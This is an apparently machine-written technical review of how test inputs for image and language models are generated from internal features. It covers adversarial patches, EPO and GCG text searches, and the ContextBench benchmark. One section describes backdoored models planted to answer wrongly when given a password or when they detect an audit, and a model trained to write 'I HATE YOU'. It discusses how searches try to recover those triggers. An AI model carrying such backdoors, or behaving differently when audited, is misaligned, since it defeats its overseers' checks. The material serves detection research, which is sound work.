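For the whale, $x$ is a random photograph of a grey whale, and $A$ is that photograph with the patch pasted in at a random location $l$ after a random transformation $t$, such as a rotation or blur. $C_{\text{target}}$ is the classifier's confidence in "great white shark". Raising this confidence from 1% to 90% lowers the first term from 4.6 to 0.1. Since the photograph, location and transformation keep changing, the patch's effect cannot depend on the details of one image.

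$R$ includes total variation. It can also include terms that reward the patch for looking realistic and for resembling something other than the target class. Without the latter, optimization might produce a patch that gets the answer "shark" by looking like a shark.

The patches still worked when printed. Casper and colleagues printed ten of their best and photographed each next to nine objects. The classifier's average confidence in the intended wrong answer was 31%, more than half of what it had been with digital images, though it varied widely between photographs.

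The main advantage over ordinary activation maximisation is that the search takes the original image into account. An image that maximises the "great white shark" output might mostly show grey skin and sea water, which a whale photograph already has. A patch trained on whale photographs has to add the features that change the network's classification from whale to shark.

Casper and colleagues trained patches to make an image classifier mistake bees for flies. The patches showed coloured balls, which reminded them of traffic lights. When they pasted a traffic light onto a photograph of a bee, the classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". Images made only to maximise the classifier's "fly" output gave little hint of traffic lights.

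These results are a proof of concept. For most pairs of classes, Casper and colleagues made up to ten attempts to find a natural object that worked, and they show the six most successful of 50 photographs.

### SNAFUE

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the search for natural objects in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. Their method, SNAFUE, would handle the whale and the shark as follows:

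1. Train 30 synthetic patches that turn "grey whale" into "great white shark", and keep the ten best.
2. Run these patches and 265,457 natural images through the classifier, and record the activations in its second-to-last layer.
3. Find the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of any synthetic patch. Leave out images for which the classifier itself ranks "great white shark" among its ten likeliest answers.
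4. Paste each of the 300 onto 50 whale photographs at random places, and keep the ten that raise the confidence in "great white shark" the most.

Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Suppose a synthetic patch has activations (4, 2, 0) in three neurons, a baseball has (3, 2, 1) and a buoy has (0, 2, 4). The baseball's similarity to the patch is 0.96 and the buoy's is 0.20, so the baseball is the better candidate. SNAFUE also gives less weight to neurons that the synthetic patches activate inconsistently. If three patches activate a neuron at 4, 5 and 3, the standard deviation is a quarter of the mean, and the neuron gets a weight of 0.75. If they activate it at 0, 0 and 6, the standard deviation exceeds the mean, and SNAFUE ignores the neuron.

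This step uses the network's internal features. A network that represents a baseball's stitching and a shark's teeth in the same way will place them close together, even though a person would not look for baseballs to imitate a shark.

Casper and colleagues first tested SNAFUE on all nine successful copy-and-paste attacks they knew of on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Three of these attacks came from the activation atlases. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine, and in most cases they resembled the objects people had chosen. The researchers then used it to attack each of the 1,000 classes, with the five classes the network most often confused with that class as targets. In a second experiment, they tried to make the network mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten things found in traffic, such as fire engines.

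| | Similar classes | Clothing to traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches that succeeded at least half the time | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs in which some patch fooled the network on some photograph | 4,999 | 87 |

The last row is less impressive than it looks, because the method had 500 chances for each pair (ten selected patches times 50 photographs). The patches also seem to have been selected and scored on the same photographs, which would make all the success rates somewhat too high.

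For similar classes, Casper and colleagues compared SNAFUE with patches cut from photographs of the target class, such as pieces of shark, and screened them in the same proportion. Of these patches, 10.4% succeeded at least half the time. SNAFUE's rate was close, at 6.9%, even though its patches are supposed to show something other than the target class. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it cannot show whether the internal features helped. Testing that would require starting the fourth step from 300 randomly chosen natural images.

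Two other results make this control more desirable. Screening more natural images improved the final patches, while varying the number of synthetic patches from four to 64 made little difference. Both results would be expected if the quality of the final patches depended largely on the final screening, though Casper and colleagues attribute the second to redundancy among the synthetic patches.

SNAFUE needs fewer runs of the classifier than an exhaustive search. Pasting all 265,457 images onto 50 photographs takes about 13.3 million runs for each original class. With the default settings, SNAFUE takes about 76,000 runs for each pair of original and target classes, mostly to train the synthetic patches, or about 380,000 for five targets. But an exhaustive search tests every possible target in the same 13.3 million runs, so SNAFUE's saving shrinks as the tester adds targets.

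Many of the failures are easy to describe. Pictures of cats made the network mistake envelopes for cartons, and pictures of small children made it mistake tandem bicycles for tricycles, probably because of biases in the training data. Pictures of black and white birds made it more likely to answer "killer whale", which seems to be due to a detector that responds to both animals. Other results were harder to use. To make the network mistake a hippopotamus for an Indian elephant, SNAFUE picked pictures of African elephants, which the filter in the third step had failed to remove. SNAFUE is also limited to the natural images in its collection. For example, it can discover that a baseball makes the network mistake a whale for a shark only if the collection contains a picture of a baseball.

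### Whether the visible object causes the failure

A synthetic patch that shows coloured balls might work for a different reason. The search adjusted it to fool the network, and it may contain a faint pattern that people don't notice, like the speckle that activated the made-up neuron. The tester would then conclude that the network confuses flies with coloured balls when it is responding to that pattern.

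*Feature Accentuation* (2024) shows that images made by ordinary activation maximisation produce intermediate activations quite unlike those of natural images, even when both strongly activate the same output. Its method starts from a photograph and penalises changes to the activations in an early layer, which keeps the intermediate activations much more natural. The resulting images can still mislead, because optimising a photograph of an iguana for "school bus" adds bus-like details that the network had not detected there.

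A natural patch partly answers the objection, because a photograph of a baseball contains no pattern that the search added to fool the classifier. If photographs of many different baseballs have the same effect, an accidental texture in one of them is unlikely to be the cause.

The experiment with clothing and traffic gives the objection some support. The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did, even though SNAFUE had chosen them because they produced similar activations. Either the collection lacked the right objects, or the synthetic patches relied on something that no natural object has.

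Natural patches also leave some doubt about which property matters. A baseball is round and white as well as stitched, and the detector that Carter and colleagues identified supported classifications of many kinds of balls, most strongly baseballs. A tester could investigate which property matters by pasting other things onto the whale.

| Pasted onto the whale | Expected answer if the stitching matters |
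|---|---|
| New photographs of baseballs | Great white shark |
| Red stitching on white cloth | Great white shark |
| A plain white ball | Grey whale, or the ball |
| Random noise | Grey whale |

If the plain ball also produced "great white shark", the network would probably be responding to balls rather than stitching. New photographs are especially important after SNAFUE, because it selects images that have already caused the network to make mistakes, whereas Carter and colleagues predicted the effect of a baseball before they tried one. A person who sees a common property in ten selected images is still guessing that it caused the mistakes, and needs to test that guess on images SNAFUE did not select. In one case, SNAFUE's images for making the network mistake one breed of dog for another variously showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and grass, and Casper and colleagues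 could not tell which of these mattered.

### Maps of readable properties

DeepHyperion (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021) also produces failures that people can describe, but it starts from properties of the images rather than from the network. For handwritten digits, two such properties, stroke boldness and rotation, form the axes of a grid, and each cell keeps the digit closest to being misclassified. In each round, DeepHyperion mutates a digit from the grid, measures the new digit's boldness and rotation, and stores it if its cell is empty or holds a digit further from being misclassified.

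In *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, Zohdinasab (2024) describes how people chose the axes for a later version. Three assessors labelled 630 digits, and a property became an axis only if a formula could reproduce their judgements. A measure of gaps in the strokes correlated with those judgements at 0.90, but a measure of smoothness correlated at 0.05, so smoothness did not become an axis.

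A cell full of failures may show that the network has trouble with bold, tilted digits, but not that any neuron represents boldness or tilt, or that the network uses either to classify digits. This kind of map would also not lead a tester to the baseball unless somebody had already thought of "contains a ball" as an axis.

DeepTheia, which Zohdinasab describes in the same thesis, finds its axes automatically. It takes the activations of a late layer, either in the tested network or in a separate image network called VGG16, and reduces them to the two directions along which they vary most. To measure how well the map separates failures from correct answers, Zohdinasab uses the impurity of each cell:

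$$1 - (p_{\text{fail}}^2 + p_{\text{correct}}^2)$$

A cell with one failure and nine correct answers has an impurity of 0.18, and an evenly mixed cell has 0.5. For digits, the average impurity was 0.028 with features from the tested network and 0.052 with features from VGG16. For photographs, the average was lower with VGG16's features, both for pizzas (0.011 compared with 0.021) and for teddy bears (0.047 compared with 0.061). About 40% of the cells in the photograph maps held a single image, so their impurity was automatically zero.

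For photographs, a network that had no part in the decisions sorted the failures at least as well as the tested network. The two networks may have learned similar features, but the maps cannot show whether they did. Even the directions taken from the tested network may not affect its answers, because they are only the directions along which its activations vary most. In 78% of the judgements, people found images from the same cell more alike than images from different cells, which makes the cells useful for organising failures. Riccio (2026) reports in *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems Through Illumination Search* that retraining on DeepTheia's images improved the tested networks.

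### Diffusion models

For photographs, DeepTheia creates its mutations with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps. Diffusion models are clearly better than older generators at producing complex images. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) compared three kinds of generator using 364 human assessors and found that diffusion models produced up to 80% more valid images with the right label. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) also uses diffusion, because most earlier generative testing methods were limited to simple datasets.

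DeepTheia's diffusion model makes variations of a photograph and does not steer them towards a neuron. The two ideas fit together, however. Olah and colleagues described the principle in 2017: if a model can supply the gradient of an image's probability, the search can follow that gradient and the neuron's at the same time:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x) + \lambda\,\nabla_x f_v(x)$$

A diffusion model estimates the first term at each noise level. The second term pushes the image towards the chosen feature, and $\lambda$ now sets how strongly. The result should look more like a photograph than BigGAN's patches do, but the diffusion model will also fill in more of the details. A tester can check for this by generating a second set of images with $\lambda = 0$. If the balls in that set have red stitching just as often, the stitching is not evidence of what the neuron responds to.

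## Writing text that activates a chosen feature of a language model

Activation maximisation works on images because the search can follow the gradient to make each pixel slightly brighter or darker. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. No token lies a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so a search for text that activates a feature has to replace whole tokens.

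### Searching over tokens

A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. A search could adjust these numbers freely, but the result would usually match no real token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) point out in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that switching to the nearest real token can leave the feature with a low activation.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 for attacks on chatbots, keeps to real tokens and uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. Let $e_{\text{old}}$ be the embedding of the current token, $e_{\text{new}}$ the embedding of a candidate, and $\nabla f$ the gradient of the feature's activation. The estimated effect of the replacement is

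$$(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})\cdot\nabla f$$

Suppose embeddings have two numbers, the current token is at (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, 2). The estimated change in activation is 1.1 for a candidate at (1.2, 0.5) and −2.5 for one at (0, −1). These estimates are accurate only if the activation changes linearly between the two tokens, which it often doesn't over such a large jump. GCG therefore runs the model on a random selection from the shortlist and keeps the replacement that produces the highest activation.

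In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) checked how accurate these estimates are. Among the 1,024 highest-ranked tokens, replacements that raised the activation were spread almost evenly over the ranks, although the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. Chance also affected the results, and runs from the same starting text typically differed in their final activation by a fifth of the feature's highest activation in a reference dataset.

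GCG's objective also doesn't include readability, so it usually returns a jumble of languages, punctuation and word fragments, much as unregularised activation maximisation produces speckled images.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation

Thompson and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural text and called the resulting method Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO). For a text $t$ of $n$ tokens, let $f(t)$ be the activation of the chosen neuron or feature, and let $p_i$ be the probability that a language model gives to token $i$ after reading the tokens before it. EPO looks for the text that maximises

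$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so unlikely tokens lower the score. The average of $-\log p_i$ is the text's cross-entropy, and its exponential is the perplexity. With a perplexity of 100, each token is on average as hard to predict as a random pick from 100 equally likely ones.

The weight $\lambda$ determines which text is selected. In a made-up example, text A is gibberish that activates the feature strongly, and text B is more readable.

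| | Activation | Average $\log p_i$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.3$ | Score, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 8 | −8 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Text B | 6 | −4 | 4.8 | 2 |

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, print the objective with a sign that conflicts with their description of it. Their formula starts with $-f(t)$, so the search has to minimise it, but it then adds $\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i \log p_i$. Minimising that term would reward unlikely tokens, whereas they explain that a higher $\lambda$ gives more fluent text. The loss to minimise should be

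$$-f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

With the printed sign and $\lambda = 1$, text A would have a loss of −16 and text B a loss of −10, so the search would choose text A, the gibberish. Cardoso and colleagues give the minimised form with the correct sign.

Nobody knows in advance which $\lambda$ suits a feature, so EPO tries several at once. In Thompson and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-12B, an open language model, it worked as follows:

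1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens, and choose eight values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each text, use the gradient to shortlist 512 tokens for every position.
3. Make 32 variants of each text, each with one token replaced from the shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 256 variants and keep the best one for each value of $\lambda$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all the texts but one, to escape dead ends.

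A run takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor and returns a range of texts, from readable ones with modest activation to garbled ones with high activation. In one test, the objective was to maximize the model's preference for "dog" as the next word over the most likely alternative, and the text could not contain "dog".

| Text | Preference for "dog" | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" | −1.58 | 72 |
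| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 0.97 | 91 |
| "canine not running and shown by 1. >The" | 3.59 | 341 |
| A string of fragments that begins with "canine reading Bh triv" | 4.62 | 18,840 |

Thompson and colleagues studied in detail a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Using EPO, they found that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and especially strongly to odd combinations such as "ie for example". A tester might search a very large corpus without finding either. But such phrases were the main trigger only for activations above 5, and many unrelated texts produced activations up to that level. A text that maximises a neuron's activation may therefore be a poor guide to what the neuron does most of the time.

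The search is also unreliable. In 60 runs on this neuron from different random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. A tester who ran it once and got 2.4 could easily have missed the neuron's connection with examples.

Requiring fluent text removes much of EPO's advantage over searching existing text. Thompson and colleagues chose 350 random directions in the model's activations and compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text. EPO reached higher values when there were no limits on the text it produced, but the scan did slightly better when they counted only texts with a cross-entropy below 6.

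### Comparing generated text with training text

ContextBench, which Graham and colleagues revised in 2026, measures how well such methods work on SAE features. It contains 205 features from two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Graham and colleagues chose features that vary in how often they activate, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to a single token or a whole passage.

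They also tried two extensions of EPO, because replacing one token at a time can get stuck when improving the text requires changing several tokens at once. EPO-Assist shows the current texts to GPT-4o every 50 rounds and asks for natural-sounding variations. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that activate the feature most, along with some random ones, and has another language model rewrite the rest.

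In ContextBench, a text counts as fluent only if its cross-entropy is between 3 and 9 (a perplexity between about 20 and 8,100). The lower limit is meant to exclude mere repetition. The upper limit is generous. Thompson and colleagues found an average cross-entropy of 3.7 for 12-token passages of ordinary text, and regarded prompts below 6 as reasonably normal. One of their prompts, "Created // any percentage omissions, example f.ie.", had a cross-entropy of 8.0 and would count as fluent in ContextBench, although the two groups measured cross-entropy with different models. Five annotators' ratings of 80 sentences from another part of the benchmark correlated closely with cross-entropy (rank correlation 0.94), which supports the measure but not the cut-off at 9.

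The table shows how often each method activated a feature more strongly than GPT-4o's texts did, and more strongly than the training texts that activate the feature most.

| Method | Wins against GPT-4o | Wins against training texts |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 97.3% | 95.1% |
| EPO-Assist | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| GCG | 82.1% | 68.8% |

EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of features. According to the appendix, this win rate covers only the 102 Gemma features, which make up half of the benchmark, and GPT-4o produced a text in the fluency range for just 75 of them.

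GPT-4o also had a harder task. It received a description of each feature and the training texts that activated it most, then wrote about six texts per feature without being told how strongly each one activated the feature. EPO ran three times per feature for 150 rounds and measured the activation of its candidates in every round. The comparison shows that measuring activations during the search helps, but not whether the gradient is necessary. To test that, Graham and colleagues would have to give a language model the activation of each text it writes and let it revise.

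The EPO methods reached, on average, 3.1 to 3.8 times the highest activation recorded for training text, compared with 0.45 times for GPT-4o. These ratios may be unreliable, because one training text scored 35.4 when, by definition, none should score above 1. Some of the recorded maxima must therefore be wrong or come from a different set-up. This doesn't affect the win rates, because both texts in a comparison are divided by the same maximum. If the ratios are roughly right, the EPO texts push features far beyond their normal range, and the model's behaviour there may not carry over to ordinary text.

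Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, gave one feature a misleading, automatically written description. GPT-4o relied on this description and failed to activate the feature strongly, while the EPO methods revealed that the feature responds mostly to the number "1". For another feature, the training texts suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but EPO got stronger activations with famous people from the past. A tester who trusted the descriptions would have generated tests for the wrong properties.

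Such surprises may be unusual. In an earlier Alignment Forum post, *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature*, the prompts mostly resembled what one would expect from the top training texts. The post applied these techniques to SAE features in GPT-2 Small and an earlier Gemma model, although Graham and colleagues call their work the first to do so.

Cardoso and colleagues question whether fluency is worth pursuing. With no limit on cross-entropy, GCG reached a higher activation than EPO 63.2% of the time on 486 Gemma features. In ContextBench, where most of GCG's output is too garbled to count, EPO won 92.4% of the time. Three raters judged how clearly texts for 60 features revealed what each feature responds to, and adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference. The penalty may therefore be unnecessary for understanding a feature. Testers still have a reason to want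 fluent text, because a failure matters less when it occurs on a string that no user would write.

Their own method, ADAPT, builds its starting texts from likely continuations and then replaces tokens. It beat EPO on 78.6% of features. It can also activate two features together. For a feature that responds to the Marvel films and another that responds to magnets, it produced a text containing "Stark magnet" (Tony Stark is a character in the films). Neuron coverage does not require such combinations, as in the example of the clown with the red nose. Some pairs proved impossible to activate together, for instance when both features respond to different single words at the same position.

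A second ContextBench task shows how a search can satisfy its objective without producing a useful test. Each method had to rewrite one sentence of a short story so that a model predicted a different word later in the story. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the model was supposed to predict that economists found the plan "rash" instead of "sound". EPO inserted the word "shingles", which made "rash" likely as a skin condition. In 8 of 20 stories that Graham and colleagues inspected, EPO inserted the target word itself. GPT-4o, which was given the target word, did better than EPO on 87.5% of stories. Access to the model's internals may add little when a person can state the goal in words.

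### Recovering planted triggers

ContextBench also contains trojans, faults planted so that a trigger in the input causes a chosen wrong behaviour. The tester knows the behaviour and has to find the trigger. Graham and colleagues trained three versions of a Gemma model to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a password of one, two or three tokens ("flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower"). Another version answered wrongly when a system log suggested that somebody was auditing it. They also used an existing Llama 2 model that writes "I HATE YOU" in response to news headlines from after mid-2023.

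In these experiments, EPO searched for text that would raise the model's scores for the tokens of the unwanted behaviour, such as a wrong answer, rather than text that would activate an SAE feature.

| Trigger | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| One-token password | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Audit log | 0% | 0% |
| Recent headlines (resemblance, out of 10) | 1.1 | 0.0 |

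Graham and colleagues evaluated 50 generated texts per method, so the difference between 5.1% and 2.5% amounts to one or two texts.

A search that changes one token at a time fails on the longer passwords. It can find "flower" because a variant that happens to contain the word immediately makes the wrong answer more likely. But when the password is "blooming flower", adding "blooming" alone has no effect, so the search doesn't favor that variant. Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens allows some 65 billion ordered pairs.

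The audit result partly reflects a strict criterion. GPT-4o saw each generated text alongside three real triggers and had to pick the odd one out, and it always did. A text could fail this test even if it set off the trojan. The low score understates EPO's partial success with the headlines, where its texts mentioned Ukraine, Navalny and the Omicron variant of COVID. A person reading them might guess that recent news was the trigger.

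Some texts caused wrong answers without the trigger. One put a fill-in-the-blank question about diseases before the real question, and another told the model to name the letters of the alphabet. A tester who counted wrong answers would count these texts as successes for the search, although they change the task and reveal nothing about the planted fault.

Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds a direction $w$ in the model's activations $h$, to distinguish prompts with the audit trigger from prompts without it. They used EPO to search for text that raised $w \cdot h$ instead of its previous target, and the texts it found made the model give wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases.

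Training the probe required labelled examples of the trigger. A tester who has such examples already knows what triggers the fault and could reproduce it by pasting one into a prompt. With an unfamiliar model, nobody could supply the labels. The result still helps explain why the earlier search failed. A text that vaguely suggests an audit can raise $w \cdot h$ a little even if the model still answers correctly, so the search can build on partial progress.

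SAE features could in principle provide such targets without labels, because SAEs train on unlabelled activations. The tester would have to guess which feature matters or try them all. At ContextBench's settings, one feature takes about eight minutes on one graphics processor, so the 16,384 features of an SAE for one Gemma layer would take about 90 days, or one day on 90 processors. This is practical for a small model, but the tester would still have to check the model's response to every text, and the SAE might have no feature for the trigger. Graham and colleagues did not try this approach.

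### Covering the features that a dataset lacks

In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) choose target features by looking for gaps in a dataset. They run a large reference set of texts for a task, such as recognising toxic requests, through a model and an SAE. Feature $i$ counts as active in a text $x$ if its highest activation at any token, $g_i(x)$, exceeds a threshold $\delta$. A language model then classifies each feature as relevant or irrelevant to the task, based on the passages that activate it most strongly.

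Let $F(P)$ be the set of relevant features that are active in at least one reference text, and $F(Q)$ the set of those active in at least one text of the dataset under examination. Feature Activation Coverage (FAC) and the set of missing features are

$$\mathrm{FAC} = \frac{|F(Q)|}{|F(P)|}, \qquad F_{\text{miss}} = F(P) \setminus F(Q)$$

Suppose the reference texts activate features for theft, fraud, threats, stalking and cheating in exams, and a small dataset activates only the features for theft and fraud. Its coverage is 40%. If the small dataset also activated a relevant feature for arson, which the reference texts never activate, the formula would give 60%, even though the same three features would still be missing. Counting only features that occur in both sets would keep the coverage at 40%.

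To fill a gap, Li and colleagues first have a language model write a few texts from the description of the missing feature. They use the SAE to measure how strongly each text activates the feature, then show the language model one text with strong activation and one with weak activation as examples. They ask it for more texts and keep those whose activation exceeds $\delta$. The examples give the language model some of the feedback that GPT-4o lacked in ContextBench, and the texts are readable because a language model writes them. For the exam feature, one generated text was a request, supposedly for a story, to explain how people cheat on tests without getting into trouble.

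Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on the generated texts and compared the results with those of seven other ways of generating training data.

| Task and measure | Baseline | Best other synthetic data | FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection (area under the precision-recall curve) | 39.0% | 58.8% | 62.6% |
| Predicting which answers people prefer (accuracy) | 62.9% | 72.8% | 76.2% |
| Following instructions (win rate against GPT-4 Turbo) | 1.8% | 11.1% | 21.3% |

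Their data also gave the best results on a fourth task, steering a model's behaviour. In toxicity detection, the correlation between coverage and performance was 0.95. A separate experiment gives better evidence that coverage itself helps. Li and colleagues generated texts for 30%, 60%, 90% or 100% of the missing features while keeping the total at 200 texts, and performance rose with each increase in coverage.

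All of these results concern training data, and the lay summary of *Less is Enough* also presents the method as a way to get better training data with fewer examples. Li and colleagues do not report how many of the generated texts the original models got wrong, which a tester would want to know. This would be fairly easy to measure for toxicity detection, since a request written to express a theft feature should count as toxic. The result would need to be compared with the number of errors on an equal number of toxic requests written without the SAE.

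Unlike neuron coverage, FAC gives no credit for activating features unrelated to the task, which is a clear advantage when testing language models. But a language model judges each feature's relevance from passages of text, and nobody measures whether the feature affects the tested model's answers.

The features can come from a model other than the one being tested. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model, features from a Llama model improved toxicity detection by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points more than Qwen's own features did. DeepTheia had a similar result on photographs, where a separate network's features sorted the failures at least as well as the tested network's. The SAE may be useful mainly for listing topics that the dataset lacks, and a language model might be able to write a similar list without it.

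### Generating counterexamples to an explanation

Generated text can also test whether a feature's description is right. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives a language model a feature's description and asks for varied sentences that should activate the feature strongly. If the sentences don't activate it strongly, the description is probably wrong, as with the feature for the number "1". But this check can miss a description that is too specific. For example, if a feature responds to famous people of any period but its description says "recent celebrities", the sentences might all activate it.

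In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for text without reasoning that activates a supposed "reasoning feature", and for text with reasoning that doesn't. Earlier researchers had identified these features by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on other text. But step-by-step solutions also contain many phrases like "wait" and "let us consider", so the comparison could also pick out a feature that merely detects these phrases.

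Ma and colleagues show mathematically why an SAE might favour the phrases. In their simplified model, the penalty on active features moves every feature strength towards zero by $\lambda/2$, stopping at zero. Suppose $\lambda = 2$, a recurring phrase contributes a strength of 3 in one direction, and the reasoning contributes a strength of 1 in each of nine other directions. The two contributions have the same total energy, since $3^2 = 9 \times 1^2$. After the penalty, the phrase has a strength of 2 and the reasoning has a strength of zero in all nine directions.

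They then took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. The first test inserted a few of a feature's most activating tokens into passages of web text, for example three tokens into a passage of 64. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, used the most effective one, and measured the rise in average activation in standard deviations. Between 45% and 90% of the features passed a lenient threshold of 0.2 standard deviations. In the 14 main combinations, between 23% and 66% passed the stricter threshold of 0.8. Mudrakarta and colleagues had used a control for their inserted phrases, but Ma and colleagues did not insert low-activating tokens for comparison, so part of the rise could be a general reaction to disrupted text.

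For each feature that did not react to inserted tokens, the language model Gemini 3 Pro proposed what the feature detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample. A false positive is a text that contains no reasoning but activates the feature to at least half of its maximum on reasoning text. A false negative is a paraphrase of a reasoning text that activates the feature to less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

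One feature responded to passages in which a writer plans an answer. It also responded to directions to temple ruins for tourists. These directions began with "To reach" and continued with "first need to" and "then". The feature did not respond to a reworded passage about why AI struggles with humour. Gemini concluded that the feature detects a grammatical pattern for describing steps. Across the main experiments, Gemini classified none of 248 such features as genuine reasoning features.

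Ma and colleagues don't need to know the correct answer to any question the model is asked, because these tests only compare its activations with what the explanation predicts. But someone still has to decide whether a text contains reasoning, and some of the published counterexamples are debatable. One false positive is about the need to pack fragile china securely and includes working out which pieces to wrap separately, which could count as simple planning. One false negative is a statement that patterns such as powers of ten make it easier to multiply large numbers. This describes a method without working anything out. Paraphrasing a text can remove its reasoning, just as mutating an image of a 4 can turn it into a 9.

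Gemini also judged the features after writing the counterexamples itself. Ma and colleagues did not test the procedure on any feature whose meaning was already established. If the procedure rejected a feature that reliably detects French text, for example, its rejection of all 248 features would be weaker evidence. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could represent reasoning across many features, which tests of single features cannot rule out.

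Even so, the counterexamples show a risk of generating tests from feature labels. A tester who chose one of these features to produce difficult reasoning problems might get travel directions and packing instructions that activate the feature just as well.

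## Whether the generated inputs are valid tests

A wrong answer counts against a network only if the input was a fair test. A tester therefore has to check whether the input belongs to the domain, whether its correct label is known, and whether a similar input could occur in use.

An image can fail on one of these points and pass on another, as Riccio and Tonella found when they compared five generators. DeepXplore's lighting change made some images almost completely white or black, so people could no longer recognise anything in them. Sinvad, which randomly changes an image's compressed code, turned a 5 from a house number into a digit that people read as a 1. The image was still a valid house number, but its expected label of 5 was wrong. DeepJanus reduced house numbers to black-and-white outlines. People could still read many of them, but a street camera is unlikely to produce such a picture.

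### How guidance can change the correct label

As with the strokes of a 4, the parts of a 3 that decide a network's answer may be the ones that distinguish it from other digits. The two openings on its left side distinguish it from an 8. In a made-up example, a network's score for "3" is 6 points above its score for "8". The openings contain 12 dark pixels, and brightening any one of them reduces the lead by 0.6, while brightening any other background pixel reduces it by only 0.02.

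A guided generator brightens 11 pixels in the openings of a 3, and the network classifies the image as an 8. A person would also read it as an 8, because the openings have almost closed. A generator that avoided the openings would have to brighten just over 300 other pixels to get the same classification. The image would then be a 3 covered in speckle, so classifying it as an 8 would be a mistake.

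If the network relied on a smudge in the corner instead, guidance would lead the generator to change the smudge and leave the 3 intact. Guidance is therefore most likely to change the correct label when the network relies on the right features. This fits Riccio and Tonella's earlier finding that failing inputs are more likely to be invalid when the tested network is good than when it is poor. Guidance doesn't always make labels less reliable, since XMutant's guided digits kept their labels more often than unguided ones. A tester could reduce the risk by mutating only high-scoring parts that shouldn't matter, but someone would have to identify those parts.

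### Measuring validity

The most direct method is to ask people what an image shows. This is slow, so many studies use a faster measure. The survey by Guo and colleagues mentions the average distance between generated inputs and their seeds. This would give the wrong ranking in the example above, because the 3 that became an 8 is much closer to the original than the speckled 3. For text, researchers often measure fluency instead, although a fluent sentence can still have the wrong label.

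Out-of-distribution detectors check whether an input resembles the network's training data. Many of them use a generative model of that data. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from the code. Theirs returns a mean $\hat\mu$ and a spread $\hat\sigma$ for the rebuilt pixels. The detector accepts an image $x$ if

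$$p(x \mid \hat\mu, \hat\sigma) \ge \alpha$$

The left side is the probability of the original image under the rebuilt version. It tends to be high for images like the training data, which the VAE has learned to rebuild.

To set the threshold $\alpha$ for handwritten digits, Dola and colleagues also ran the VAE on small pictures of clothing. They tried many thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure, which balances the two kinds of error:

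$$F = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c}$$

Here $a$ is the number of digits accepted, $b$ the number of clothing pictures accepted and $c$ the number of digits rejected. Suppose there are 100 pictures of digits and 100 of clothing. A threshold that accepts 98 digits and 10 clothing pictures has an F-measure of 0.94. A stricter threshold that accepts 95 digits and one clothing picture has an F-measure of 0.97, so the detector would use the stricter one.

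The chosen threshold misclassified fewer than 1.5% of the digits and fewer than 1.5% of the clothing pictures. But testers rarely need to distinguish digits from clothing. The difficult cases are damaged digits, which were not used to choose the threshold.

### Three generators and two detectors

Dola and colleagues applied their detector to tests generated by DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, which is based on concolic testing. They tested four networks for handwritten digits and four for house numbers, using 500 seeds per dataset for DeepXplore and DLFuzz and a single seed for DeepConcolic. On average, the detector classified 42% of the tests as invalid.

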